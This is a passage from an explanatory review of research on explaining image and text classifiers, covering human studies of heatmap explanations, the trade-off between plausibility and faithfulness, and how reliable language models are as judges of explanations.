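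The second experiment comes closest to using feature-level questions to improve a classifier. Workers looked at ten explained posts and marked the words they thought the original classifier shouldn't use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers. After three rounds, accuracy on the websites had improved considerably. The rounds took under 11 minutes of work in total for each final classifier. The workers agreed fairly well about what to delete. With the better way of choosing posts, they removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers had picked 174 of those.

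The procedure works when the implausible words are shortcuts, as they mostly were here. If workers had cleaned the classifiers that Qu and colleagues trained on product reviews, they might well have deleted "problems", which seems an unlikely sign of praise but helps the classifiers. A developer who uses this method therefore needs test data from a different source, such as the websites, to check whether the deletions helped.

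### Predicting what the classifier will do

Trust is a vague measure, and a student can name snow as the classifier's cue without knowing how it would classify a new photo. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky and wolf test with a stricter measure. They showed people five photos with the classifier's answers and explanations, then asked them to predict its answers for seven new photos without explanations. Each person did this three times. The researchers also ran the test on leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape, and on photos of kit foxes and red foxes. They recruited 1,150 people online, and the results come from the 723 who passed the screening.

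Each person saw at most one type of explanation. One group saw none, and another saw a map of the visually striking parts of the photo, calculated without the classifier. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the classifications were wrong, so people who named the right animal would have predicted the classifier's answer only half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, with statistically significant improvements over no explanation in bold.

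| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | **84.8** | 60.0 |
| Input × gradient | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | **83.4** | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0** | **85.0** | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | **74.9** | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5** | 82.6 | 53.7 |

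The husky result supports the original study, this time with a proper comparison group. But no method helped with the foxes, and the method that worked best for the huskies did worst there.

Colin and colleagues then checked whether faithfulness scores from the deletion test predicted which methods would help. They found no useful relationship. If anything, the relationship was inverse, with some of the least useful methods getting the best deletion scores. They conclude that faithfulness metrics are poor predictors of usefulness and warn that focusing on them too heavily may make explanations less useful.

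I'd read this as evidence against relying on the deletion test, not as evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter.

 

The comparison covers six methods and one measure, and Picard and colleagues showed that the deletion test's ranking depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels. The map unrelated to the classifier is as unfaithful as an explanation can be. In the husky task, it left people slightly worse at predicting the classifier than no explanation did, while Grad-CAM raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. An explanation evidently needs some connection to the classifier to help people predict it, even if a better deletion score beyond that point doesn't help them further.

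Explanations were more useful when the highlighted regions looked different from one class to the other. A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on a fox's ears, but both kinds of fox have ears, and the map doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Snow is much easier to recognise as the reason, because it is either in the photo or not.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

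A person who knows that a classifier is sound in general still has to decide when to overrule it. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help with this. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, mostly about classifiers that identify bird species. Some explanations were heatmaps, and others matched parts of the photo with similar parts of training photos.

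In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. The researchers hid the names of the species so that people had to use the explanation. The table gives the percentage of predictions that participants believed.

| Photos and method | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
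| Birds, BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| Everyday images, Grad-CAM | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Everyday images, BagNet | 66.0 | 64.4 |

On average, people believed 71% of the correct predictions and 60% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the second figure to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. They may be right, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, so some of the belief could come from a general habit of saying yes. The small difference of 11 points is a better measure of how well people told correct predictions from incorrect ones.

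In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. People with Grad-CAM heatmaps picked the right class 71.2% of the time when the classifier had identified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had made a mistake. When asked instead which class the classifier had chosen, they were right for 53.6% of such mistakes. So when the classifier was wrong, the heatmaps helped people work out its choice but barely helped them identify the bird. Chen, Feng and colleagues would predict this, since an explanation can't reveal an error to someone with no knowledge of the task to compare it with.

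Hiding the species names made that outcome more likely, so it doesn't show that a bird expert would do no better. But the researchers also tried everyday images with the correct label shown, and accuracy fell slightly in most comparisons, so knowing what was in the picture evidently didn't help people choose between heatmaps.

People's confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap fitted the object, so overlap with an object mask is a poor substitute for asking people. Participants still wanted explanations, even though these hardly helped them to catch mistakes. Before they would switch to a model without explanations, they required it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as driving.

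### Neurosurgeons reading brain scans

The participants in *HIVE* were neither experts nor responsible for anyone's health. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to read 25 brain scans each. Every scan showed a glioma, a type of tumour, and the doctors had to decide whether it was grade IV, the most aggressive, or grade II or III.

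For each scan, a doctor gave an initial judgement, then saw the classifier's answer and could change the judgement, then saw a heatmap and could change it again. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which the researchers had picked from 16 methods because it scored best on faithfulness. The doctors also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely "the highlighted area of the color map" matched "your clinical judgment".

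On their own, the doctors were right 82.5% of the time on average. This rose to 87.7% when they saw the classifier's answer and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The classifier alone was right for 88% of the scans. According to the paper, earlier experiments on diabetic eye disease, guessing people's ages and criminal justice also found that a model's answer helped people but highlighting the important features added nothing.

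In their later paper, Jin, Li and Hamarneh reanalysed these data to find out whether doctors accept a classifier's answer more readily when the explanation seems plausible.

| Doctor's final decision | Decisions | Mean plausibility | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the classifier's | 649 | 6.45 | 7 |
| Different from the classifier's | 95 | 3.82 | 4 |

The difference is large and statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was. They take it as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make people more likely to accept an answer.

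But agreement is a weak sign of trust. As the researchers acknowledge, with only two possible answers, a doctor who ignores the classifier will often agree with it by coincidence. In the original study, the doctor's initial judgement matched the classifier's answer in 615 of 759 cases, before the doctor had seen the answer or the heatmap. After seeing the heatmap, doctors changed only 13 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. So the plausibility ratings can't have been related mainly to doctors changing their minds because of a heatmap.

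Agreement with the classifier could also influence the heatmap's rating, rather than the reverse. A doctor who has just decided that a tumour is grade IV, and sees that the classifier gave the same grade, may rate its heatmap more highly. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because a doctor could take "your clinical judgment" to mean the grade as well as the relevant part of the scan. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly giving doctors a more or less plausible heatmap for the same answer, or by asking for the rating before revealing the classifier's answer.

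The ratings for individual scans suggest that plausibility is an unreliable way to check answers. The heatmap for one correct answer had a mean rating of 3.13 on the 10-point scale, while the heatmap for one wrong answer had a mean rating of 6.65. The researchers note a possible problem with the second scan's official grade, so the classifier's answer may have been correct. Doctors also disagreed about every heatmap, with standard deviations between 2.4 and 3.0 points.

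### When people and a classifier do better together

Jin, Li and Hamarneh use a simple model to show what plausibility would have to do to improve decisions. A person either accepts the classifier's answer or rejects it and decides alone. Let $m$ be the classifier's accuracy and $h$ the person's own accuracy. The person accepts a share $a_r$ of the classifier's right answers and a share $a_w$ of its wrong ones. If the person is equally accurate on both sets of cases, their combined accuracy is

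$$T = m\,a_r + h\left[m(1-a_r) + (1-m)(1-a_w)\right]$$

The first term covers right answers that the person accepts, and the second covers everything the person decides alone. If people accept answers because they seem plausible, but plausibility is unrelated to whether an answer is right, then $a_r$ and $a_w$ are equal. $T$ is then a weighted average of $m$ and $h$, so the combination can never do better than the classifier or the person alone, whichever is better.

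Suppose the mount classifier is right for 80 of 100 reviews, and a person working alone would be right for 75. Two explanation methods each produce plausible explanations for 60 of the reviews, and with either method the person accepts the classifier's answer exactly when its explanation is plausible.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with plausible explanations | 48 | 56 |
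| Wrong answers with plausible explanations | 12 | 4 |
| Reviews the person decides alone | 40 | 40 |
| Of those, decided correctly | 30 | 30 |
| Correct decisions in total | 78 | 86 |

The two methods are equally plausible on average, but X makes the result worse than the classifier alone and Y makes it better. With Y, the person corrects 12 of the classifier's mistakes and changes 6 of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 6 corrected and 8 made wrong with X. If people accepted 71% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, as in *HIVE*, the total number of right answers would be 80.2, almost no gain over the classifier.

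The neurosurgeons' decisions can be counted in the same way. At the end of the study, doctors had the right grade in 43 cases where the classifier was wrong, and the wrong grade in 54 cases where it was right. By this count they did slightly worse than the classifier would have done alone. (The average of 88.5% gives each doctor equal weight, including six who stopped early.)

Real doctors also violate the model's assumption that they err equally often whether the classifier is right or wrong. Before getting help, they were wrong in 14% of the cases the classifier got right and 44% of those it got wrong. The second figure comes from only three scans, but it makes sense that scans that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people. Rejecting a wrong answer then helps less than the formula suggests, because the doctor may well make the same mistake.

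### Misleading explanations

The 12 plausible explanations that method X gave for wrong answers are misleading. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) call this danger the "white box paradox", where an explanation meant to make people more careful can instead persuade them to trust bad advice.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that choosing explanation methods for their plausibility makes this problem worse. They compared 16 methods on 370 classifications of brain scans, from five networks that differed only in their random starting values. They measured plausibility as the share of the highlighted area that fell inside the tumour outlines people had marked. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was high and the network gave the correct tumour grade a low probability. Methods with higher average plausibility had a higher percentage of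 misleading explanations, and the correlation was strong.

This result is largely to be expected. As a method's heatmaps move towards the tumour, plausibility will usually rise for right and wrong answers alike, and the number of misleading explanations rises with it almost by definition. A method that always highlighted an empty corner of the scan would produce no misleading explanations, but no helpful ones either. The result does show that none of the popular methods became plausible only for right answers. To compare methods fairly, researchers would also have to count the plausible explanations of right answers, as in the table for X and Y. The analysis is also based on only about 40 mistakes, because the networks were right about 89% of the time.

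Differences in faithfulness between the methods may not explain the pattern, because five methods with similarly high faithfulness scores showed the same tendency. The researchers caution, though, that five methods are too few for a statistical test.

They also predict long-term damage. A plausible explanation increases trust in one answer, but users who discover that the answer was wrong may lose trust in the whole system. The neurosurgeon study doesn't show such a loss. Average trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when doctors saw the classifier's accuracy figures, and was still 6.6 after 25 scans. But the published procedure has no step in which doctors learned the true grades, and people who never find out that an explanation misled them have no reason to lose trust. Testing the prediction would require a longer study in which participants learn the correct answers.

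### Should plausibility be a criterion?

Jin, Li and Hamarneh treated plausibility as a clinical requirement in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), which says that users need to verify decisions and find possible errors by judging how plausible the explanation is. In their later paper, they still want users to be able to do both, but they no longer assume that a more plausible explanation helps.

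Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they argue that human reasons are the wrong standard for an explanation of a classifier. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there, not what the astronomer expects. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same argument and adds that a picture of an object's outlines can look like a good explanation even though it has nothing to do with the model.

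They also argue that a plausibility score combines the effects of the classifier and the explanation method. If developers train a classifier to rely on the tumour and explain it with the same method, plausibility may rise because the classifier has improved. That improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the explanation method is any better. If only the method changes, a higher score may just mean that the pictures look more convincing. Their data suggest that such scores don't transfer well between tasks, since the plausibility of 12 methods on brain scans correlated only moderately with their plausibility on knee scans.

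An explanation does not have to be plausible for a reader to understand it. For example, a classifier may recognise a bee partly from the flower in the photo. A heatmap that highlights the flower is puzzling by itself, but if a text label names the flower, a reader can understand what the classifier did and object to it.

Their alternative is to measure whether plausibility is useful for a particular purpose:

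$$U = \operatorname{corr}(P, G)$$

$P$ is the plausibility of each explanation, and $G$ is the truth about what the user wants to know. For someone checking individual answers, $G$ is whether each answer is right. In the mount example, $U$ is 0 for method X and 0.41 for method Y, although their average plausibility is the same. An earlier study by the same group found modest correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 methods on brain scans, using the probability the network gave the correct grade. Another study by the group, on brain and knee scans, found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong answers.

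*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medicine, instead keeps plausibility as a criterion but scores it independently of fidelity, its term for faithfulness. In its example, a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights this text would score low on plausibility and high on fidelity. A third score, for usefulness, covers whether the explanation is relevant to the clinical task and whether the user can interpret it.

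The snow classifier example supports the framework. A faithful explanation of its answers would be implausible for all ten photos, including the eight it got right, so plausibility would not indicate which answers were correct and $U$ would show no benefit. But the explanations were valuable because they exposed the shortcut. Separate scores would draw attention to this combination of high fidelity and low plausibility. Jin, Li and Hamarneh could reply that the purpose here is to detect a bias, so $G$ should be whether the classifier has one. That works when experimenters have planted the shortcuts, but a hospital considering a new classifier doesn't know which biases it has.

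The example of methods X and Y supports Jin, Li and Hamarneh's argument. If the two methods were equally faithful, they would get the same plausibility and fidelity scores in the framework, even though one leads to 78 correct decisions and the other to 86. Their usefulness scores might not differ either, because a clinician could find a misleading explanation both relevant and easy to interpret. The difference between the methods shows only when right answers are compared with wrong ones.

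A high $U$ isn't enough, however. The system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlights words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would get an excellent score without explaining anything. Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept this, and want every explanation method to pass tests of faithfulness and of how many misleading explanations it gives. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because both require a separate measure of faithfulness. Someone who follows the framework could also meet most of the objection by reporting plausibility separately for right and wrong answers.

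The two requirements can still conflict. Suppose a network uses only the tumour and gets the grade wrong. A faithful heatmap covers the tumour, so doctors find it plausible and are misled. The only way to make the heatmap look worse is to misreport which part of the image the network used. Jin, Li and Hamarneh suggest telling users how often misleading explanations occur, and showing the second most likely class with its own explanation. *HIVE* tested something similar with its four-way choice. When the classifier was wrong, people found the right bird 32% of the time with BagNet's heatmaps, and about as often as by guessing with Grad-CAM's.

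More specific explanations might help more. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they gave doctors no explicit reasons and no descriptions of clinical features. A doctor has little reason to object to a heatmap that covers the tumour, since anyone would look there. If the explanation named a feature, such as a bright rim around the tumour, the doctor could check whether the rim was there and whether it indicated grade IV. None of these experiments asked doctors such questions, so we don't know whether the answers would separate right grades from wrong ones any better than a rating of the whole map.

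## Language models as substitutes for human judges

Asking doctors about every feature in every explanation would take a lot of their time, so researchers increasingly ask language models instead. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) describes user studies of explanations as often costly, slow and hard to scale. *XAI-Arena* (2026) adds that researchers lack a reproducible way to assess explanations from a human point of view. A language model can judge thousands of words overnight, and another team can rerun the same prompt. The model's answers are useful only if they resemble those of the people it replaces.

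### What researchers ask the models

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues used seven language models in place of the participants in an earlier study of two types of explanation. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, though some did so better than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that this was a single study in one domain, and that practitioners mainly need to know how people would rank several explanation methods. It therefore compares the rankings produced by 14 models with those from five human studies.

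A language model can get every rating wrong and still rank the methods correctly. Suppose people give one method an average of 3.0 and another 3.6. A model that rates both a point too high gives them 4.0 and 4.6, which is the right order. If it overrates the first by 1.0 and the second by 0.2, it gives them 4.0 and 3.8, which is the wrong order. The model can reverse the order only if its errors on the two methods differ by more than people's ratings do.

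*A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to score heatmaps directly, from 0 to 5. The top score requires the highlighted area to cover the whole object and nothing else. Under this strict standard, the heatmap of a classifier that sensibly recognised a bird by its beak would lose marks for leaving out the rest of the bird.

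Language models can also supply the reference answers, as GPT-4 did for Lu and Ma. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this for explanations of language models' outputs, where no human marks exist. It argues that large models are competent substitutes because they share the biases of the model being explained. That could also be a drawback, since a judge with the same biases may rate that model's shortcuts as reasonable.

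### Judging concepts one at a time

The closest thing to a feature-level question is in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, May 2026), which explains image classifiers' decisions with concepts such as "wheel" or "sea". The method erases concepts from a network's internal representation of an image and checks whether the decision changes. One type of explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the decision when all others are erased. The other is a minimal set whose erasure changes the decision. These two tests are much like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, respectively.

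Each concept in an explanation has a sign, positive if the network represents it as present and negative if it represents it as absent. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the true class, the predicted class and a list of concepts, and asked it to label each concept relevant or irrelevant. They then sorted the explanations into three categories:

| Category | Positive concepts | Negative concepts |
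|---|---|---|
| Fully plausible | All relevant | All irrelevant |
| Partially plausible | A mixture of valid and invalid concepts | A mixture of valid and invalid concepts |
| Fully implausible | All irrelevant | All relevant |

One explanation for correctly classified ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", all positive. "Sausage" presumably kept it out of the top category.

Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but many were only partially plausible. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, generally had the highest percentage of plausible explanations, followed closely by ResNet18. VGG19, an older network, had the lowest percentage and relied more often on irrelevant concepts.

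VGG19's poor result may come from the method used to find concepts. Canizales and colleagues translate each network's representation into CLIP's and back again, which should leave the strength of every concept unchanged. In one check, the strength of "horns" fell from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19, but only from 0.77 to 0.65 for ResNet18. They acknowledge that the translation, rather than the network's reasoning, may explain the difference. Another result raises doubts about faithfulness. When they edited the concepts out of the pictures themselves, for example by replacing the sea around a ship, 96% of the decisions stayed the same. They found that the networks still represented the missing concepts, probably by inferring them from the rest of the picture.

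The judging also has weaknesses. The researchers cite water in pictures of ships as a spurious concept, yet their prompt gives Gemini "wet" as a relevant concept for "ship". The prompt counts a concept as relevant if it provides useful information about the class, which most shortcuts do. For misclassified images, a concept counts as relevant if it fits either class. When a network mistakes a deer for a car, "traffic" therefore counts as a plausible reason, although people wouldn't accept it as a reason to call a deer a car. The rule for negative concepts is generous too, because the absence of almost anything unrelated to the class counts as a valid reason. The researchers don't report checking Gemini's labels against people's, so the percentages show only which concepts Gemini labels relevant under these definitions.

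### Comparing the model with people

Such a check needs a benchmark, because people don't agree perfectly with each other either. Researchers usually measure how well the model agrees with each person, then compare this with how well people agree among themselves.

In the invented answers about which way each word in the mount review should count, two people picked at random agreed 62% of the time. A model that gives the answer "towards negative" for every word agrees with seven people on "cheap", two on "fit" and all ten on "poor". That is 19 matches out of 30, or 63%, so a model that doesn't distinguish between words appears to do slightly better than a person. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and it is 0 between this model and every person whose answers varied.

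Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, ran this kind of test in August 2026. Their study is about sentences, not classifier features. Each set of four sentences describes the same event with a different person doing it. For example, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a ball on a soccer field. Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics sorted 120 such sentences into four levels of plausibility. The average kappa between two people was 0.529, and between GPT-5.1 and a person it was 0.530. (A second analysis in the paper gives 0.540 for GPT-5.1.)

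Two averages could be similar by chance, so the researchers also used a non-inferiority test. They recalculated the difference between the two averages on 10,000 resampled versions of the data. A model passed if, in at least 95% of them, its agreement with people was no more than 0.05 below people's agreement with each other. The table gives the value that 95% of the differences exceeded, so a model needs a value above −0.05 to pass.

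| Judge | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.085 | **−0.026** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | **−0.043** | −0.053 |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.065 | −0.059 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.066 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.137 | −0.122 |

Only the two results in bold pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes in one mode and narrowly fails in the other, so its result depends on the choice of 0.05 as the margin.

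Passing means that the model is about as good as one more rater, which is worth little if the raters hardly agree. When Baghel and colleagues asked whether each person's profession would be recognisable in a photograph, the average kappa between people was only 0.277. The model came close (0.210), but the researchers treat this part as unvalidated because people are not a reliable benchmark for it.

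A judge with good average accuracy can also do poorly on the hard cases. For sentences that were somewhat implausible, like the one about the hockey player, the best judge was only 57% accurate. All 11 combinations of model and settings got the same five of these 30 sentences wrong, and a majority vote was less accurate than the best single judge. Combining judges helps only if their mistakes differ, and language models may make the same ones.

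The developer of a review classifier most needs good judgements about hard cases, such as the words "fit" and "problems". *STRIVE* gives some reason to expect models to do worse on these words than on "poor" or "the". But a model that can tell whether a ballerina belongs on a soccer field may still not know which words should count in a review, so researchers would have to repeat the test with their own features and the people whose judgement they want to replace. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), for instance, compared language models with 38 people, mostly researchers and students, whose answers may differ from those of patients or shoppers.

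### Judges misled by plausible explanations

A model that agrees with people under one prompt may behave differently when the prompt includes an explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with models that take both images and text. Each model received a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with each answer.

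Their main measure is the correct rejection rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects:

$$\text{CRR} = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{the answer is wrong})$$

One of their datasets tests visual grounding, the ability to connect words with objects in a picture. Half of its 240 proposed answers were wrong. The table shows the averages for 12 judges, in percent.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (CRR) | Right answers rejected |
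|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73.0 | 13.7 |
| A plain explanation | 57.5 | 4.0 |
| A plain explanation and a red box around the object named | 50.3 | 3.6 |

Judges accepted 42.5% of the wrong answers when given a plain explanation, compared with 27.0% without one. They accepted even more when a box marked the named object, although the box showed only where that object was. A heatmap that covers the right object in a brain scan or a photo gives similar reassurance.

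Overall accuracy hides most of this. Since half of the answers were right, average accuracy fell only from about 80% to 77% when the judges saw plain explanations, because they also stopped rejecting so many right answers. To separate the two effects, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which gives one number for how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones ($d'$) and another for how reluctant it is to accept anything ($c$):

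$$d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})\right]$$

IRR is the share of right answers rejected, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. In the main dataset, with 180 questions and 14 judges, plain explanations lowered $c$ by 0.39 on average, meaning the judges became more lenient. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by $d'$, showed no clear change. Unlike *HIVE*, the study compares judgements made with and without explanations, but its judges are models instead of people.

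The judges responded to the content of the explanations. Generic text that could accompany any answer made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, misled them no more on average than plain explanations did. In the main dataset, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though GPT-5.6 Luna was misled on the grounding set. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, raising one model's correct rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but lowering another's by 1.0.

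These judges were deciding whether an answer was right, not whether a feature should count. The result applies most directly when someone shows a model a classifier's decision and explanation together and asks whether the decision makes sense. A misleading explanation can then fool the model, as it can a person. It is safer to ask about the decision first, in a separate prompt, and about each feature afterwards.

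### Written reasons change the ratings

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, studied how people and models rate plausibility. They took 100 commonsense questions from the datasets SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. For example, one question is where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote one reason for and one reason against each answer. For "bedroom", the reason for was that bedrooms are quiet and private, and the reason against was that many people share one.

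Five people rated the answer in each of the 200 question-answer pairs from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") after reading a reason supporting it, five after reading a reason against it, and five after reading both, for a total of 3,000 ratings. Another 1,000 ratings without any reasons came from an earlier study. Seventeen language models rated every pair under all four conditions, adding 13,600 ratings. The table shows how far the average rating moved from the average without reasons, with SocialIQA first and CommonsenseQA second.

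| Reason shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Correct | −0.26 / −0.44 | +0.26 / +0.25 | +0.42 / +0.31 |
| For | Wrong | +0.47 / +0.45 | +0.88 / +1.03 | +0.82 / +0.92 |
| Against | Correct | −1.39 / −1.08 | −1.70 / −1.74 | −1.09 / −1.21 |
| Against | Wrong | −0.49 / −0.45 | −0.74 / −0.76 | −0.45 / −0.47 |
| Both | Correct | −0.75 / −0.65 | −0.60 / −0.54 | −0.32 / −0.36 |
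| Both | Wrong | +0.05 / −0.17 | +0.16 / +0.25 | +0.22 / +0.30 |

Oddly, people rated correct answers lower after reading a reason supporting those answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. But the ratings without reasons came from an earlier study, so a difference between the two groups of raters could also have contributed.

Comparing the ratings given with reasons for and with reasons against avoids this problem, because both sets come from the new study. The gap between them was 0.6 to 1.1 points for people, 1.6 to 2.0 for OpenAI's models and 1.3 to 1.5 for the other models. The reasons therefore swayed the models more than they swayed people. The ratings from OpenAI's models may have changed most because another OpenAI model wrote the reasons. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may react differently.

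The direction of these effects probably carries over to questions about features. Whether the word "fit" should count against a mount has no definite answer either, and a rater who reads that customers mostly mention the fit when a part doesn't fit will probably find the word more plausible. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over, because nobody in this study judged a feature or saw a classifier's decision, and the human raters were all English speakers in the US. Palta and colleagues suspect that people may be easier to persuade on technical subjects, where they know less, but note that facts may constrain the arguments there.

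A rater who changes a rating after reading a reason may be right to do so. The reasons in this study pointed out possibilities without adding evidence, but a sentence about how customers use "fit" does add evidence, much as phrases like "no more problems" helped people in the study by Qu and colleagues. A researcher who wants to know what people or models expect of a classifier should therefore collect their ratings before showing any reasons. Giving raters true reasons for some words and invented reasons for others, then collecting a second round of ratings, would show whether they learn from the evidence or accept whatever they read.
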